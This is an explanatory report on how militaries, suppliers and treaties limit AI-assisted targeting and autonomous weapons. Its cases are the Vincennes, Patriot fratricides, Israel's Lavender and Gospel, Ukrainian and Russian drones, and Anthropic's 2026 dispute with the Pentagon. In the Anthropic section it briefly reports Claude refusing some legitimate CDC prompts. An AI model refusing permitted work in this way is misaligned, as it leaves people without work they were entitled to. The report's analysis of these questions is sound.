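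The ship's magnetic tapes settled the matter. A courier took them to a naval laboratory in Virginia, where analysts reconstructed the flight second by second and identified many of the buttons the operators had pressed. Testimony from the Sides agreed with the tapes rather than with the memories of the Vincennes crew. But the tapes could not show how Rogers and his two main advisers had used their consoles.

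The error first came to light because an airliner was missing, and the tapes later showed how it had happened. If the ship had hit a small private plane with no flight plan, the "confirmed kill" might have stayed in the record.

### Patriot in Iraq

In the first Patriot case, the initial error was in the software. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, an RAF Tornado returning from Iraq was beginning its descent to its base in Kuwait when a US Patriot battery's radar screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The battery queried the aircraft's transponder and got no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

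The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. Patriot's computer used very broad criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles because they covered missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado coming in to land met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

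Several human and technical failures then let the wrong label through:

- Patriot crews trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the airspace.
- The battery had not loaded the simpler set of friendly codes that all coalition aircraft used.
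- The Tornado's transponder had failed, probably through a loss of power, without warning its crew.
- The route back to base took no account of where the Patriot batteries were.

The crew was also monitoring up to 50 tracks, according to a US Central Command report cited by FlightGlobal. They could still have avoided this accident by waiting, because, according to the inquiry, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

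The crew followed the rules of engagement for self-defence, but the defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that those rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft. So the main fault lay with the people who set such broad criteria and permissive rules, and neither "machine error" nor "operator error" describes it well.

The inquiry took 12 months, even though investigators had the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses. The Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* attributes the delay to a study of the transponder and to trouble getting American technical data in a format that British systems could use.

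On 2 April 2003, less than two weeks after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18. Its pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk and died instantly, according to The Register (2004). The AI Incident Database, which reproduces The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), lists the case as a misclassification by Patriot followed by approval to fire. If so, human approval again failed to stop a software error. But the entry is only one line long, which is too little detail to divide the blame as the British inquiry did. White's death does show that any precautions US commanders had added since the loss of the Tornado were not enough.

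### Did the limits get tighter?

After the Vincennes inquiry, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised better displays of critical information and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Crowe wanted the main screen to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and wanted a more formal procedure for designating targets in areas where airliners fly. The regional headquarters revised its radio warnings because the old ones did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing. Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-threat officer, but Carlucci had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice, and nobody was disciplined.

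These sensible changes would help a crew recognise an airliner, but none of the measures Crowe and Crist discussed would narrow the grounds on which a captain may fire. Crowe thought that Rogers had "no other prudent or responsible course", so he had little reason to change the rule. The published inquiry leaves out most of the rules of engagement, so the Navy may have tightened them in secret.

The Navy had responded differently to an attack the year before. In May 1987 Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 American sailors while its Phalanx gun was in standby. Commanders in the Gulf then received broader permission to fire, under revised rules emphasising that they did not have to wait until someone shot at them. The later wrongful shot that killed 290 civilians led instead to better screens and more testing. A force that learns mostly from its own losses would behave this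 way, though two cases prove little about armed forces in general.

After the Tornado was shot down, the RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry called for a transponder check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Britain had also taken steps to fit all its Tornados with a new identification system. These measures make friendly aircraft easier to recognise, but they don't protect an airliner or a neutral aircraft that happens to match Patriot's criteria.

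Britain could not change those criteria itself. The inquiry recommended that British liaison officers follow up on American actions, but the published summary records no change to Patriot's software or rules. After the inquiry, a senior RAF source told FlightGlobal that poor identification between coalition aircraft and Patriot remained a "chink in our armour".

Both inquiries ended too early to show whether the changes lasted. One lesson from the Vincennes remains in general policy. U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 now requires that controls make clear to operators which actions are theirs and which are the system's. The rule covers design, so a captain whose controls are clear can still have very broad permission to fire.

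### How much freedom should the machine have?

Missile defence is the best argument for loose limits. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last 3 kilometres to a ship in ten seconds. If a sailor needs eight seconds to notice the alarm, understand it and press a button, the gun has only two seconds to fire. Requiring approval for each shot would therefore make the gun nearly useless. The risk to bystanders is also low because, as Sari notes, forces have mostly used such guns away from civilians.

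The argument is weaker when the target might have people in it. Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and the Patriot crew had about one minute. Both had enough time to check an altitude or let a track develop.

A rough calculation shows how sure a captain should be that an aircraft is hostile before firing. Suppose that 37 people die if the captain holds fire against a real attacker, as on the Stark, and 290 die if the captain fires at an airliner. If all lives count equally, firing saves lives on average only when the probability that the aircraft is hostile is above 290/(290 + 37), or about 89%. If the attack would kill 300 sailors, the threshold drops to about 49%. In both cases, the captain needs real evidence that the aircraft is hostile. Crowe instead required evidence that it was not, writing that Rogers could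 suspect the aircraft "until proved otherwise". A naval officer might reply that a captain's first duty is to the crew, and the rules of engagement did make defence of the ship the captain's primary responsibility.

Predictability is another reason for tight limits. Corn, who teaches law at American University, told ABC 17 News that commanders need confidence that a system will stay within the law. Machine learning makes that confidence harder to get. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy report, warns that software trained in one environment can give confident but wrong answers in another, and that enemies will feed it misleading data. It also argues that human supervision "collapses under realistic operational conditions", partly because of automation bias. That claim is too broad to apply to every system, but it fits the Tornado case well.

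Commanders can avoid much of this conflict by setting speed and target type separately. A battery can fire automatically at tracks that only a missile could produce and wait for a person to decide on everything else. In 2003 that would have meant criteria based on Iraq's actual missiles, which would not have delayed fire against those missiles. Narrow criteria could miss a weapon nobody knew the enemy had, so a commander would have to widen them as intelligence changed.

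### The 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the guidance that all the US armed services follow when choosing and attacking targets. It did not publish the text, and the change became public only when Bloomberg reported it on 25 June. According to Amoussou's summary of that report, *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (2026), a person initiates every action under existing procedures, whereas the new doctrine envisages AI starting certain steps under human supervision.

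How big a change this is depends on which steps AI initiates. Wondrasek (2026), in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, quotes the doctrine's phrase "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and concludes that commanders will go from initiating strikes to supervising strikes that AI starts, which they can veto. The phrase doesn't establish that, because an "action" could be a missile launch or sending a drone back for a second look at a building. The retired general David Deptula made the relevant distinction in Task & Purpose, between AI that supports the process of finding and striking targets and AI that controls it.

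A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, and that military personnel still make every decision to use force. That may well be true of today's tools, but the doctrine describes systems that could come later. According to Wondrasek, the doctrine also warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and says AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, but gives no ethical guidelines for resolving them.

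Moving from approval to monitoring changes what happens when the supervisor runs out of time. Suppose software proposes 30 actions an hour and a supervisor needs four minutes to check each one, so 15 get a proper check. The other 15 wait if every action needs approval, but happen unchecked if actions go ahead unless someone objects. That may be acceptable for another drone flight, but it would be reckless for a strike on a house.

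Autonomous weapons still need the senior review, even with the doctrine in place. But that review does not cover software that nominates a house as a target and assigns a drone to watch it, so the main limits on those earlier steps would be the doctrine and any orders the commander gave.

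## How far do Israel, Ukraine, Russia, China and Britain limit their systems?

Outside the United States, the most detailed evidence about limits comes from Israel. Israeli soldiers and officials have told journalists how they checked the targets that software proposed in Gaza, but the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes much of their account. The evidence on Ukraine and Russia comes mostly from interviews, ministry statements and wreckage. China and Britain have set out their positions mainly in policy documents.

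### What Lavender and the Gospel do

Lavender assesses people. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call. They said the software learns from data about known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then looks for the same characteristics among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and rates almost everyone from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. According to a Washington Post investigation carried by the NZ Herald, being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing address and phone number could raise a score.

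Somebody has to decide what score is high enough to make a person a target. According to one of Abraham's sources, a senior officer called B., this threshold kept changing. Officers attacked people with lower scores on days when the list ran short. At its longest, the list held 37,000 names.

Lowering the threshold adds people who are less likely to be militants. If 10,000 people score above 80 and 9,000 of them are militants, the list is 90% accurate. If officers lower the threshold to 70 and that adds 5,000 people, of whom 3,000 are militants, accuracy falls to 80%, even though the software hasn't changed.

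The Gospel, or Habsora, deals mainly with places. The Post's sources said it combines the results of hundreds of algorithms that analyze intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks. It outputs the coordinates of suspected tunnels, rockets and other military targets. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging. An analyst vets each suggestion, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the "target bank", the military's list of researched targets.

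The IDF wanted these tools because analysts found targets too slowly. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the Gospel produced 100 a day.

Neither tool establishes where a person is at a given moment. The military used tracking software for that, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted an officer when a marked person entered the family home. An alert could be out of date by the time of the strike. In the later part of Abraham's article, reposted by Green Social Thought, a source describes a target who was at home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the building at 3 a.m., after he had moved elsewhere with his family. Two other families with children were inside.

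### Checking the names

About two weeks into the war, Abraham's sources said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They found it was right about a person's link to Hamas 90% of the time, and the army then let officers adopt its lists wholesale. With a 10% error rate, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people wrongly marked as militants. That is not a count of deaths, because the air force did not attack everyone on the list.

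With 400 names, the margin of error would be only about three percentage points. A bigger problem is that the result applies to the threshold in use when staff drew the sample, and officers later changed that threshold. The result also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers, under a loose definition of "Hamas operative". If the checkers used the same definition, they would have counted a wrongly marked rescue worker as a success.

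B. described spending about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant, just to confirm that the target was a man. The reasoning was that the armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a woman's name probably meant a mistake. But B. also said that most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones that a militant had passed to a son, an older brother or some other man. Listening for a male voice could catch a phone given to the militant's wife, but not one given to another man.

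Other soldiers described more varied checks. According to the Post, vetting a recommendation from either tool took between three minutes and five hours. Confirming a Lavender prediction had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence, but the requirement dropped to one at the start of the war, and some poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division attacked people without any confirmation.

*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, The New York Times, 2024) reported that verification differed from unit to unit. Some officers would confirm that a person was a militant only after overhearing them talk about being in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The 20-second check was therefore probably the practice in some units in the early weeks, but not across the whole army throughout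 the war.

A former senior official told the Post that reports to higher-level commanders did not distinguish algorithmic findings from human ones. Commanders who wanted to make up for a weak check lower down by scrutinizing the software's findings more closely would not have known which ones they were.

Some of the officers defended the method. B. trusted a statistical tool more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another officer thought a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time, and accepted that mistakes would kill civilians. B. has a point, since grieving soldiers make mistakes too, and nobody has published their error rate for comparison. But this supports using the software alongside a proper check, and the officers were describing software that had replaced the check.

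### How many civilians a strike could endanger

The IDF also limited how many civilians a strike could be expected to kill. Its protocols have four levels, which allow zero, up to 5, up to 10 and up to 20 expected civilian deaths. Kingsley used military orders and interviews to reconstruct how the rules changed.

| Date | What officers could approve |
|---|---|
| Before October 2023 | Often only strikes expected to harm no civilians; sometimes up to 5 deaths, and rarely 10 or more |
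| 7 October 2023 | Up to 20 deaths per strike, on a mid-ranking officer's authority |
| 8 October | All strikes together could endanger up to 500 civilians a day |
| 10 October | No daily limit |
| 5 November | More than 10 only with special permission, if the target was a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat |
| Late January 2024 | More than 10 only with special permission for nearly all targets except the most senior Hamas commanders |

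The first of these orders came hours after Hamas-led fighters had killed about 1,200 people in Israel. A senior officer quoted by Ynetnews said the military had to carry out thousands of strikes quickly, so it had to delegate decisions that senior commanders normally made.

The number of civilian deaths the army allowed rose with the target's rank. Abraham's sources said it allowed 15 or 20 for a junior militant and, on several occasions, more than 100 for a battalion or brigade commander. One source said the army accepted about 300 deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, who commanded Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade. Kingsley's sources confirmed that senior generals, or sometimes political leaders, approved a few strikes that endangered more than 100 people.

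American rules for strikes on Islamic State were much tighter. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in that campaign, said the number of civilian deaths allowed in a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero, and that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of US Central Command.

The Israeli ceilings did stop some strikes. B. said that after the first week the allowance for a junior militant fell from 15 to 5, which made attacks "really difficult" because officers could not bomb a house when the whole family was home. Then their superiors raised the number again. B.'s account does not quite match Kingsley's dates, and B. may have been describing orders to one part of the force. It is still rare direct evidence that an external limit prevented attacks, and it also shows how easily commanders could raise the limit once it did.

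A shortage of bombs also saved some people. According to Abraham's sources, the army would not attack a junior militant in a high-rise, because that required an expensive precision weapon. One officer said the army stopped the mass bombing of junior militants mainly to save munitions for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon.

A ceiling on expected deaths protects people only if the estimate is close to the number actually in the building. For many strikes, Kingsley found, officers used a simple model. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with pre-war levels to estimate what share of residents remained. Officers then assumed that the same share of a building's pre-war residents was still inside:

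expected occupants = pre-war residents × share of the sector's residents thought to remain

The model badly undercounted people when the displaced crowded into one house. Sixteen members of the Malaka family lived in a building in Gaza City before the war, but 52 people were there on 16 November 2023, when the military bombed it while aiming at a tunnel. If the model had used an estimate that 20% of residents remained, it would have predicted about three people. Two brothers who survived counted at least 42 dead, more than twice the highest standard allowance. The phone network had gone down several hours earlier, so tracing the residents' phones might also have suggested that the house was empty.

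A soldier told the Post about a similar program that used traffic-light colours. A building turned green, and could go to a commander for a decision, if its estimated occupancy was 25% or less. Because this threshold is a proportion, a block with 200 pre-war residents would be green at 24% occupancy, with 48 people inside.

From November 2023, American special operations officers repeatedly warned the Israelis that the estimates were dangerously inaccurate. Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance to look for civilians, but little or nothing changed for at least several weeks.

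### The Israeli military's account

The IDF (2024) calls it "completely false" that Habsora and Lavender select targets autonomously, in a public explanation last updated in October 2026. It says that Habsora suggests objects for an analyst to investigate, and that Lavender is a database that cross-references existing intelligence on members of armed groups. Under the rules it describes, analysts may not identify a target from either tool alone. A trained analyst must examine the evidence independently, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. An operational commander then weighs the expected civilian harm from that strike and decides whether to attack.

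If units followed these rules, three people could each stop a bad proposal, which would seriously limit the system. The rules are consistent with some of the soldiers' accounts, because some units could rely on Lavender alone even if the army forbids it. The military told The New York Times that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on it alone. Records of overruled nominations would support that claim, but the IDF's public explanation includes none, and it describes the intelligence directorate's procedure without publishing the text.

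In a statement published as The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the IDF said it did not use AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This denial is harder to accept, because in 2023 the head of the data science centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave a lecture about software that did something very similar. The officer said it found "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants, and that the unit ranked the results and set a threshold. The officer also stressed that people made the final decisions. Abraham obtained the footage and slides from the lecture, and three of the Post's sources independently described Lavender's scores.

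The military may have meant that a score is not an identification, or that the lecture was about a different tool. Its description of Lavender as a database has some support, since Kingsley's sources also describe a database of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses. But a database can hold a score next to each name, so the description leaves open whether software produced the score.

The IDF told The New York Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October and that its forces had consistently acted within the law. It also denies setting the acceptable number of deaths by category of target. In principle, a ceiling on expected deaths can determine who may approve a strike, while the officer still judges in each case whether those deaths would be excessive. Abraham's sources said that officers did not make this judgement for junior militants.

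Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four Israeli digital tools, taken together, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Outsiders can compare testimony with strike sites and death records, but they cannot rerun the software. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* also says that nobody can fully judge the reported claims without access to the military's systems.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that Israel was using a new, classified AI platform to search for clues to the movements of Iranian leaders. The military's public explanation covers only Habsora and Lavender, so it doesn't describe what checks apply to the newer system.

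### Ukraine's drones

In Ukraine, the pressure towards autonomy comes mainly from jamming. Small attack drones usually need a radio link to a pilot, and jamming often breaks it in the last part of the flight. According to The Decoder, citing research by CSIS, software that steers the drone through those final seconds raises the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, so a target takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. One Ukrainian company sells a module that does this for $50 to $100.

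With this kind of guidance, the pilot picks the target and the software follows it, which makes the drone semi-autonomous under the American definitions. The pilot may still know little about the target when choosing it, because the software can lock on from up to 2 kilometres away, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. At that range a vehicle may be only a few pixels on the pilot's screen. If the link then fails, nobody can call off the attack, even if a closer view would show that the vehicle is an ambulance.

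Ukraine's long-range drones are more automated. The defence ministry told Euromaidan Press (2026) that an operator flies the drone to a designated target grid, where onboard systems take over navigation and targeting. Whether this counts as an autonomous weapon depends on whether a planner has already picked the object inside the grid or the software selects one.

Firstpost, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported a night mission in which three drones flew to a Russian position chosen by people, and the drones' software jointly determined when to strike. In January 2026, Charter 97's *NYT* (2026) summarised reporting that drones able to target and attack without a person in the final stage were becoming more common. CSIS had found that each AI application then in use covered a single function, such as reconnaissance or navigation, and that none handled everything from finding a target to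 striking it. These findings are compatible, because a drone can finish an attack on its own even if it did not find the target on its own.

Only one account describes Ukrainian drones finding and attacking people on their own. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said that in mid-2024 ten small drones flew towards Russian positions near Chasiv Yar with no communications link, searched for targets and attacked what they found. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said of this mode, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. Operators later sent piloted drones to check, and found that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck.

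The Ukrainian government has not confirmed this test, as Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes. The report of it relies on one person's account, and drones that send back no video may leave no other evidence to check. The piloted drones could show who was lying in the field afterwards, but not why the software had picked them or whether any had been trying to surrender.

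Kokhanovskyy's drones must have had some operating limits, since somebody chose where and when to send them. If the area contained only Russian soldiers, those limits might have protected civilians, but they would not have protected a wounded soldier, whom it is also illegal to attack.

Descriptions of Ukraine's written rules conflict. UNITED24 Media reports that defence ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets in the final stages of interception. The same article states that Ukraine has no official policy or framework on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. Small Wars Journal describes a stricter rule that prohibits any use of AI in the final stage, which is hard to reconcile with the ministry's statements about its long-range drones.

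The most likely explanation is that the ministry expects a person to confirm the target before the software takes over, and that no broader policy covers what happens if the link fails before the person has done so. Without the text of the rule, outsiders cannot tell whether a given attack broke it. None of these accounts includes a strike that the rule stopped.

Developers disagree about how much autonomy to allow. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, a developer named Azhnyuk argued that computer-guided interceptors, which shoot down attack drones, can see a target sooner than a person and react faster. Azhnyuk expected there to be thousands of these interceptors by the end of 2026. Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Yuriy Myronenko, said the country was close to finishing such a system and had partly built it into some devices.

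Yet the BBC found Ukrainian developers cautious about systems that rely entirely on AI. One company it visited, DevDroid, makes machine guns that use AI to track targets, but a person controls them remotely.

Armies have a good practical reason to let a person decide when to fire. Near the front line, Ukrainian and Russian soldiers may be a few hundred metres apart, in muddy clothing that looks much the same on camera. A machine gun that mistakes a returning patrol for an assault kills its own side's soldiers, whereas an interceptor that mistakes a bird for a drone only wastes a little money. As with American weapons, the incentive to avoid killing friendly troops protects them better than it protects civilians.

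But there is political pressure in Ukraine to give drones more autonomy. In April 2026 Kyrylo Budanov, the head of the president's office, called for drones that can identify targets independently, according to Cyber Daily's *Ukrainian official advocates for artificial intelligence, autonomous drones for battlefield deployment* (2026).

### A Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia

The best physical evidence of a drone choosing a target comes from a Russian attack. On 6 July 2026 a small winged drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and hit a wall, and its debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined this wreck and others, and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which cites a New York Times article.

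*A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the drone's wreckage contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer for running AI, with unencrypted object-recognition software.

Ukraine has an obvious interest in the conclusion, but this is much better evidence than one developer's recollection because independent engineers could examine the same computer and run the same code. They could work out what kinds of object the software looked for and whether it needed a person's confirmation before diving. They would find it harder to learn what instructions the crew had before launch, or whether anyone was watching.

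The drone was apparently heading for the petrol station and crashed on the way, so the three deaths do not show that the software mistook people for a military target. If the software chose the station, the moral error began with whoever sent a weapon into a city to look for targets of that kind.

Russia has said at UN talks on autonomous weapons that people should keep control of them, but that each state should decide how. This commitment is so loose that Russia could claim to have met it because people loaded the target types and launched the drone. No Russian limit is known to have stopped a strike. Outsiders can check Russian practice mainly when a drone crashes or Ukrainian forces capture one, so they learn most about the weapons that failed.

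### China's narrow definition

China supports a ban on some autonomous weapons, but has defined them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. In 2018 it told the UN talks that it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not their development. It defined such a weapon as one that works without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it starts, and can learn by itself to do more than people expect. A drone that hunts for soldiers on its own would fall outside this definition if it had a working abort command, or if its software stayed fixed after launch.

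China later proposed sorting autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should ban, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. The "unacceptable" category kept most features of the 2018 definition. Small Wars Journal lists China, the United States and Russia among the powers that tend to resist new binding rules because they want to keep their options open.

Some Chinese military writers have been more doubtful about the technology than China's diplomatic position might suggest. They have warned in print that commanders may not understand why an AI system recommends something, and that an enemy could corrupt its data. An officer who takes those warnings seriously would want a person to check each target. Other writers see faster decisions as the main attraction of AI. Both groups are arguing about what the armed forces should do, so their articles don't show what orders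 Chinese missile units actually have.

RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* describes AI as integral to modernising targeting work in several militaries, including those of China, Russia, Ukraine and Britain. This description shows that they use AI, but not how much a Chinese officer checks in practice before approving a target. China's diplomatic statements do not show this either, because they contain no procedure that an investigator could compare with a strike.

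### Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement"

Britain has published more about its limits. In a 2022 policy on AI, the Ministry of Defence ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". A person can meet this standard by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand. Like the American phrase about human judgment, the standard does not require anyone to approve each attack.

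Unlike limits set before launch, a supervisor can react to a bus that drives into the area an hour later. Under the policy, officials and commanders decide which method suits which setting.

Britain's Ministry of Defence turned its AI principles into internal rules in 2024 with a directive, JSP 936. Each main part of the defence organisation must name a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. Project teams must assess a system's ethical risks throughout its life, and riskier projects need approval at a higher level.

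These rules apply to AI across defence, not only to weapons, so they cover software that ranks houses for bombing. In the United States, such software is exempt from the senior review. The broader coverage is an advantage because the Israeli evidence suggests that advisory software can do as much harm as a weapon that fires by itself.

Anyone can read the British rules and hold ministers to them. But to check whether a particular targeting program had met the rules, a member of Parliament would need its risk assessment, the conditions its approvers imposed and its test results. To learn whether the rules had ever changed an attack, the member would also need records of rejected or altered strikes.

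### The five states compared

| State | Main limit | Is it published? | Can outsiders check it? | Has it stopped a strike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | An analyst's check, an officer's approval, a commander's decision and a ceiling on expected civilian deaths | The IDF describes the procedure without publishing it; journalists revealed the ceilings | Partly, through soldiers' testimony and evidence from strike sites | Yes, according to an officer who described the cut to five deaths |
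| Ukraine | A person must verify the target | Press reports describe the rule, but inconsistently | Rarely, because a drone without a link may leave no log or video | No known case |
| Russia | People keep control, by whatever method the state chooses | Yes, as a diplomatic position | Mainly by examining crashed or captured drones | No known case |
| China | Support for banning a very narrow class of weapons | Yes, as a diplomatic position | The position contains no procedure to check | Diplomatic statements cannot show this |
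| Britain | "Context-appropriate human involvement", with risk assessment and approval of AI projects | Yes | They can read the rules, but need project records to check compliance | The published rules cannot show this |

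## Can suppliers or treaties add limits that armed forces do not choose?

Armed forces and their governments set the limits described so far and can loosen them when they become inconvenient, as Israel did with its ceilings on civilian deaths. A supplier or a treaty could in principle keep a limit in place even when a military wants it removed. The best-documented attempt by a supplier is Anthropic's, in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon.

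### Anthropic's contract terms

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose language model, in 2024. The history of the dispute, which is mostly uncontested, comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in one of the two resulting lawsuits. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military work allowed offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

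The ban on autonomous warfare went further than US policy, which lets a weapon choose and attack its own targets if it passes the senior review or falls into an exempt class. A use could therefore be lawful, have the Pentagon's approval and still break the contract. But the ban largely did not cover decision-support software, so Claude could still help an officer rank targets.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform that gives its staff access to AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy extended the "all lawful uses" demand to all the department's AI contracts.

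Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off. Hegseth might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Lin later pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, because the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to it.

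### The blacklisting and the two lawsuits

On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March, and the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Yet on 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

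The Pentagon had acted under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The table draws on Lin's ruling and the case history in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| | District court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | A 2010 defence procurement law against sabotage by adversaries | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
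| Early ruling | Suspended the blacklisting in March | Refused on 8 April to suspend it |
| Main ruling | 27 August: the government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism | 25 September: the designation stands, by two votes to one |
| What followed | A permanent order against the measures | Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case |

The Pentagon had warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Lin found that the company cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. The appeals court's majority instead worried about the model itself. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.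 At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The closest example in Lin's account comes from 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the commercial model, which has more built-in restrictions than the one for national security work. The incident shows that refusals built into a model can interrupt legitimate government work. It is much weaker evidence that a contract term could do so, because a contract term doesn't change the software and can't make it stop.

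While the courts deliberated, the Pentagon replaced Claude. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Michael as saying on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models. Work on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's intelligence and targeting software, had moved "months ago". By early October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether.

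As of 20 November, the appeals court had not decided whether to rehear the case, but Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. Anthropic argues that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A win could clear the company's name and recover lost business, but it would not restore the ban on autonomous warfare, because even Lin's ruling lets the Pentagon lawfully end its contracts and choose another supplier.

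### Who should set such limits?

The Pentagon argues that commanders are accountable to an elected president and to Congress, which writes the laws, whereas nobody elected Anthropic. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the company's bans.

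A fixed ban that everyone knows in advance does not delay a commander under missile attack, because the commander uses something else for that task. A commander in that position can't wait for a company's reply, but Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

Anthropic's case was mainly about reliability. Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from knowing how its models behave and fail, and said that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. The company also offered to help move the Pentagon to another supplier. Reliability is a good argument for a limit that lasts until a model passes demanding tests, since developers often know about failures that customers haven't seen yet. It is a weaker argument for a permanent ban, but Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

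A company can decline a sale without a democratic mandate, but it would need one to control how an army fights with other companies' tools, which Anthropic did not try to do. Declining a sale comes closer to that kind of control when the army has no other tools, and Michael admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake. The Pentagon had good reason to find more suppliers, but it could have done so without banning its contractors from all dealings with Anthropic.

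### What a supplier can enforce

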